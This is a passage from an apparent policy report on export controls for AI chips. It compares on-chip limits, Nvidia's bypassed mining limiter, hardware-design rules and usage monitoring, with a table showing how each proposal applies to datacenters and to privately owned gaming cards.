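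A fixed set has a privacy advantage because it doesn't have to report anything about its owner's work. But no such chip exists, and Ansari rates the chip-level version as speculative. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, so the owner needs a secure way to replace them. Someone who broke the protection on only a few devices could use them to connect separate groups. Training methods are also changing, and Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using machines on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. A small group of fast chips is enough to run many trained models, which is mostly what Chinese buyers want graphics cards for.

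### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers could not find them. On 25 February Nvidia launched the RTX 3060, a gaming card with a limiter that cut its speed by about half when it detected Ethereum mining. *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* reported that miners in China soon got round it.

In May 2021 Nvidia introduced versions of most of its RTX 30 range with limited mining speed, and these limits held up better. Miners recovered part of the lost speed, and one program that promised to recover all of it turned out to be malware, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*. Then the mining-software company NiceHash restored full speed, which several outlets confirmed in tests. This took a full year, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's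 GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. Digital Trends later reported that two users' cards mined at full speed after the users installed new Nvidia drivers.

Detecting Ethereum mining was easier than detecting AI use, because mining was one well-known calculation, while AI programs vary widely and change all the time. Even so, Nvidia's limiter lasted only about a year against card owners who could earn money by defeating it. A year's delay helped gamers during a shortage, but it would be less useful to BIS because a datacenter may use a chip for several years.

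Another software restriction on Nvidia's gaming cards failed. Nvidia's drivers let GPUs exchange data directly with one another only on its datacenter products, but in June 2024 a start-up published software that removed this restriction on the RTX 4090 (*Whack-a-Chip*, 2024).

### Designing the difference into the chip

A limit is harder to remove if the chip lacks the necessary circuits. The RTX 5090, for example, has no circuits for fast links to other chips. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) argue in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* that rules based on hardware features like these could replace the marketing-based test for datacenter chips. Such rules could also steer makers towards gaming chips that are inherently poor at AI.

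One study modelled many possible chip designs and found that theoretical arithmetic speed is a loose guide to how well a chip runs language models. Adding suitable design limits to the performance measure made the range of results among chips that met the rule up to 42 times narrower. The study also found designs within the existing limits that would generate text 27 per cent faster than a restricted chip, which suggests that a maker can meet the current thresholds and still produce a very good AI chip.

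This approach would let BIS classify the RTX 5880 Ada from its circuits, without asking what Nvidia meant it for or monitoring it after the sale. But it is hard to choose features that AI needs and games do not, especially as games increasingly use small neural networks to sharpen their images. Ning and Wentzlaff's evidence also comes from models of chips. So does the evidence in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026), where simulated limits on a chip's memory system slowed some AI work by up to 80 per cent.

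### Which proposals could reach gaming and workstation cards

Classifiers work on gaming cards. Rahman and Tajdari's tests included the RTX 5090, and a version of their classifier trained on the other eight GPU models made no mistakes on the RTX 5090's undisguised jobs. The obstacle is collecting the readings. A cloud company can do this for the cards it rents out, but a household or private workshop has no reason to send its readings to anyone.

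Most proposals deliberately leave these owners out, as Huizenga's June draft of the Chip Security Act does. CNAS (2024) recommended using on-chip mechanisms mainly on specialised datacenter chips. O'Gara and colleagues report that high-end datacenter AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, so rules limited to those chips would affect few people.

| Proposal | Large datacenters | Cards in private hands |
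|---|---|---|
| Provider's logs and classifiers | Usable now, if the provider is honest | Only if a cloud company rents them out |
| Current probe on each GPU | Possible at sites that allow access | Impractical |
| Power meter for the building | Promising for one large training run | Little use, because the loads are small |
| Signed usage records | Several years away | Possible on new cards, but the owner would have to share the records |
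| Fixed sets and link caps | New chips only | Little effect, because gaming cards already have slow links |
| Limits in the chip's design | New chips only | New chips only, with no help needed from the owner |

Large datacenters are easier to monitor because of their size and regularity, and this also applies to one full of workstation cards. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judged that governments could check how datacenters use AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, but it assumed that they had agreed to let each other do so. A datacenter in Shenzhen with 5,000 RTX Pro 5500s would be big enough to monitor with a power meter or a classifier, but its operator has no obligation to install either.
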